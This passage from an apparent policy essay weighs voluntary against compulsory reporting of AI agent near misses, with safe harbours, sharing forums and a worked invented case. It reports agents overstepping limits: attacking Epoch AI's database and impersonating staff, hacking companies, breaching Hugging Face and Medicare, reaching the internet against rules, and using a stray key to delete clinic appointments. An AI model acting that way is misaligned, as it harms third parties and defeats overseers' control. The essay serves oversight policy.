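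Sharing safety information should never count as meeting a duty to report. Otherwise a company could warn its competitors and tell the state that it had already disclosed the event. This rule creates duplicate paperwork, as already happens in US cybersecurity. A common form that several authorities accept would reduce the duplication.

The Frontier Model Forum also wants the reverse rule, under which taking part in a sharing forum would not expose a company to reporting requirements. A narrow version is sensible, because neither membership nor a warning to other members should by itself make an event reportable. A broader version would exempt events that a company had discussed in a forum, which would let companies avoid reporting events by sharing them there. An event that met the reporting threshold before the company shared it should still meet it afterwards. Even under the narrow rule,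 other members may learn of a serious event that the company involved never reports, and they have no duty to tell anyone. Whistleblower protection for those members' employees would help.

De-identification works poorly for rare disasters in an industry with six or seven large companies. It works better for near misses, because a recipient can combine forty similar events but has nothing to combine a single death with. However, readers of de-identified reports cannot see when the same company has reported the same fault five times. The recipient can reduce this problem by keeping the company's name in its own records and removing it only from what it sends out.

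Finally, authorities need a duty to share lessons from reports with the industry by a set deadline. Arnold and Llerena point out that most of a report's cost comes from producing it, so a state that leaves it in an office with little authority wastes the money. They also note that some state laws restrict what officials can pass on from companies' assessments of their internal use of AI. GovAI would require developers to plan how they will fix a failure, have someone check that they did, and ensure that the lessons reach the industry. This work takes staff, and attackers can learn a method from a careless warning. The Frontier Model Forum reasonably asks governments to build the capacity to act on reports while they create the duty to file them.

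### Precise triggers can still be broad

The Frontier Model Forum wants lawmakers to tie reportable events to concrete thresholds or categories of harm, and to consult the companies that would have to report. It argues that vague definitions lead companies to report inconsistently and that overly broad ones make serious cases harder to notice.

Experience with car safety supports the first point. According to Wei and Heim, when a US regulator was unclear about which documents on safety defects manufacturers had to hand over, they denied that defects existed or gave confusing answers. One manufacturer later recalled vehicles for the same faults the regulator had identified.

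But a precise trigger can also be broad. For example, "an agent under test connected to a system its operator had not approved" is easy to apply and would cover far more than the state laws do. The Forum's advice on precision is therefore compatible with a much wider reporting duty than its members might want.

The Forum also warns that short deadlines produce unreliable reports if they are set as though the company already knows the cause. Arnold and Llerena's two-stage approach addresses that concern without delaying the first notice.

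### The case for voluntary near-miss reports

The Frontier Model Forum accepts that near misses can matter for safety but says voluntary channels "are generally better suited to surfacing and analyzing them". It fears that broad mandatory triggers would discourage companies from sharing early warnings.

The likely number of reports is a better argument than that fear, for which there is little evidence. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1% caused major harm. They also cite an estimate that near misses may be up to 300 times as common as harmful events. If AI developers caused ten harmful incidents a year and the highest ratio held, they would have to report 3,000 near misses a year, or about eight a day. If an official spent one working day on each, a state would need about 14 people to read them, far more than New York's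 new office had in September. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues say that how California sorts incident information is one of the early choices that will shape its system for years.

A further difficulty in AI is that automated monitors catch many of an agent's near misses, so the count depends partly on how sensitive a company makes its monitors. A company that installed a better monitor would have to file more reports than a careless rival running the same agents. If those reports could lead to penalties, a duty to report near misses would discourage companies from looking for them.

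Voluntary disclosure also has a recent success. *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator* (Neely, 2026) describes a test in October in which the evaluation firm Trajectory Labs gave AI agents an impossible task and told them never to give up. The agents looked for answers on the live website of the research group Epoch AI, where they tried to attack its database and impersonated its staff. Nobody was harmed and no regulator required a report, yet both organisations published detailed accounts.

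Neely thinks each of them stayed honest because they were certain the other side would publish. That is plausible, but it limits what the case can prove, because there is no other side to publish when a company's own monitor stops a script in its own sandbox.

### The case for compulsory near-miss reports

In September 2026 GovAI, a non-profit research organisation, published a brief in which Zaheed Kara proposes extending mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use. Independent investigators would examine sufficiently serious incidents and near misses, and developers would need more reliable ways to show whose agent did what. Kara also proposes testing safe harbours to encourage early and candid reports.

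Kara's main evidence is that the public learned of recent incidents from independent researchers, government evaluators, AI companies and the companies their agents had breached, even though several jurisdictions already required reporting.

Voluntary disclosure can also be slow. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that OpenAI waited a month after discovering the Medicare breach before telling the Australian government, and then emailed a general public inbox. A reporting deadline would have removed roughly a third of the three-month delay, but removing the rest would have required better detection. Google waited nearly two months to tell the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside lab's test, and did so only when the *Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

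Companies may never disclose some agent activity. *Deviant Machines* (2026) cites a dataset that the research group Transluce built from public traces outside the developer's control. The dataset moved the date of the earliest known agent activity from May back to March, two months before any disclosed incident, and possibly to November 2025.

Supporters of voluntary reporting can fairly reply that most of these examples were not near misses, because agents had entered other people's systems. A law that made unauthorised access reportable even when nobody was hurt would cover the breaches at Hugging Face, Medicare and Google's three companies, but not the thousands of scripts that monitors might stop each year.

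OpenAI's early warnings are harder to answer this way. In late May, an internal team saw an agent reach the internet when it should not have. If OpenAI had had to report this within 15 days, a state would have heard by about mid-June, roughly four weeks before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. Even if the state had done nothing, someone at OpenAI would have had to write the event down, and the leaders who handled the July outage might then have known about it.

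Mandatory reporting also makes it possible to measure risk, which counts of voluntary reports cannot do, as aviation showed. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* gives the example of self-driving cars in California. Every company that tests them on public roads must report collisions, and the state also has records of the miles driven, so researchers can calculate a collision rate. For AI agents, the equivalent of miles could be the number of runs. Forty stopped scripts would be alarming in a thousand runs but might not be in ten million. Voluntary reports do not reliably supply the number of stopped scripts or the number of runs.

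### Designs between the two positions

Some frameworks avoid the dispute by treating reporting and sharing as one category. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) defines incident reporting to include the documentation and sharing of incidents, security breaches, near misses and threat intelligence. Under that definition, a jailbreak warning to a competitor and a notice of a death both count as incident reporting, which makes it hard to give them different protections. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) also groups reporting with near-miss sharing, but its index assesses legal duties, coverage of near misses and sharing arrangements separately.

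*An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) proposed a framework with three channels. Organisations would have to report certain incidents, individuals and groups could voluntarily report others under clear guidelines, and members of the public, journalists and watchdogs would have their own accessible channel. One authority would set minimum requirements for agencies to adapt, and an independent agency would investigate significant incidents. The proposal, published by CSET, was based partly on healthcare, where voluntary reporting had missed incidents and produced data that analysts could not compare.

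The public channel matters most where no company monitors how a model is used. Matias and Zhang cite researchers at the University of Toronto who showed in June that AI models running on people's own computers could power a worm that adapts as it spreads. The model's developer would have no logs of such an attack, so the first reports would have to come from the victims.

The hybrid framework covers who reports in more detail than where near misses belong. Sidhu and colleagues record that Dixon and Frase argued in 2025 for mandatory reporting of near misses and of all incidents, whatever their severity, although near misses seem to fit more naturally in the voluntary channel. Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* describes a simpler proposal. Companies would have to report deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure and threats involving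 chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials, and could voluntarily report near misses and operational failures. That would be easy to run, but reporting the Hugging Face breach might well be voluntary.

A government could also add a financial incentive to a voluntary system. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* suggests that developers pay a kind of bond before joining and get it back in stages for taking part in good faith. This would discourage members from taking more information than they share, although a developer that never joined would lose nothing.

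The remaining option is to make near-miss reports compulsory and protect them, as Denmark did for aviation. Kara's duty to report is close to this if it comes with a safe harbour, but could be much less useful without one. A coalition of more than 120 organisations has proposed a scheme called SAFE, under which companies would preserve evidence of AI agent incidents, notify affected parties and publish de-identified findings. TinyFish's *flight recorders without immunity*, a technology vendor's newsletter, objects that SAFE copies aviation's near-miss reporting without immunity for those who report or an independent body to hold the data.

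The evidence for protection is stronger than the evidence for or against compulsory reporting, so a sensible design would start with protection and require only information that officials can use. Arnold and Llerena would let companies combine and anonymise reports and file many of them periodically. *Deviant Machines* recommends counting contained cases as well as failures.

Companies could combine these ideas by reporting each quarter how many near misses of each type they had, and in how many runs. They would send a separate, protected notice within days only when a single safeguard, or luck, had prevented harm. Sharing the technical details with other developers would be voluntary.

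This would keep the number of individual reports manageable and still reveal the rate. It would also start arguments about what counts as a safeguard, and the totals would be hard to interpret unless each company described its monitors. Nobody has tried this exact combination.

### Whether separation serves the developers

Critics can object that keeping the channels apart gives AI companies a respectable way to keep embarrassing information private. *The Courtesy Regime*, a commentator's newsletter, notes that the companies' disclosures about the Hugging Face breach were "acts of discretion" and that they could have said nothing. The suspicion is reasonable because the main advocate of separation is a body the companies fund.

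Several of the seven choices do nothing to address this objection. A use limitation, de-identification and the rule about joining a forum all reduce what a regulator can do or what the public can see. A separate recipient helps only if it is accountable to someone other than the industry and has to publish. NASA's public database meets both conditions, but the Forum's exchange does not.

Three rules answer the objection better: sharing never discharges a duty to report, facts stay unprotected, and lessons must be returned. But the first has no effect where there is no duty to report, and Fischer and Presta write that no AI breakout so far has clearly met the states' threshold. So the objection is largely correct under present American laws. A wider reporting trigger that did not depend on injury would do more to answer it than any rule about channels.

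Regulators also need a way to check what companies tell them. According to Fischer and Presta, OpenAI reported the Hugging Face breach to the EU's AI Office, which judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. Even if the law did not require that report, an authority that can investigate does not have to rely only on the facts the developer chooses to report. Kara's independent investigations would serve the same purpose. METR and Redwood's review of the breach left out a subject at the company's request, which these investigations would not have to do.

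A wider reporting duty would even help the more open companies. Arnold and Llerena observe that under a voluntary system, companies that offer information attract more scrutiny than those that cooperate less. If every company has to report, being open is less of a disadvantage.

None of these designs fully resolves the objection. The public would not see the engineers' frank analysis, and nobody could check whether they would have written it without protection. Where people have been hurt, independent investigators should therefore publish their own analysis.

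### One near miss under a complete design

Suppose a country has adopted all seven choices, along with the quarterly counts and the short notices. A safety body without power to punish receives the notices, and a separate regulator receives reports of harm. On a Monday, the agent in the invented case finds the forgotten access key and writes its script. The monitor stops it, and nothing else would have, so the company must send the safety body a notice.

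| When | Who learns | What they learn | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | The company's engineers | Everything in the logs, which they must preserve | None, because logs are facts |
| Tuesday | Members of its sharing forum | Where the key was, how the script worked and which monitor caught it | The forum's limits on use |
| Thursday | The safety body | The company, date and model, which safeguard failed and which held | No use in enforcement |
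| Friday | Every developer, in the forum or not | A warning to search test environments for stray keys | No company name |
| Within 30 days | The safety body | The engineers' analysis, with a chronology | Privilege for the analysis only |
| End of the quarter | The regulator and the public | Near misses by type and number of runs, across all companies | Combined figures |

In the first week the regulator sees only Friday's warning. It can still question any developer under its ordinary powers, and it can demand the logs. Present state laws would have allowed the company to tell nobody.

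The following Monday, engineers searching older logs discover that, a week before the near miss, another agent had used the same key in an environment the monitor did not yet cover. The agent had reached a clinic's booking system and deleted some appointments. One patient missed a treatment and ended up in hospital.

The company calls the clinic that day so staff can restore the appointments and check on other patients. It also has 72 hours to send the regulator a report under its own name. The 72 hours start on the second Monday, because before then the company had no facts suggesting that anyone was hurt. Neither the earlier notice nor the warning to the forum counts as the report. If the company missed the deadline, the safety body would tell the regulator that a report was due.

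The regulator cannot use the near-miss notice against the company, but it can use the logs, the chronology and the new report. The safe harbour covers the script that the monitor stopped, but not the injury. If the patient sues, a court can order the company to hand over the logs and the chronology, but the engineers' analysis stays privileged. Independent investigators examine the case and publish their findings.

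Other developers need a second warning that tells them to search their old logs for agents that used a stray key, because the first told them only to look for the keys. The statistics also need a rule for counting repeated failures, since Sidhu and colleagues say it is an open question whether these count as one incident or several. Here the company would record one near miss and one incident with the same cause.

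The company found the injury only because it searched its old logs. Another company that had only cancelled the key would have kept its safe harbour and never learned about the patient. To keep its safe harbour, a company should therefore have to search its past logs for the same fault by a fixed date.
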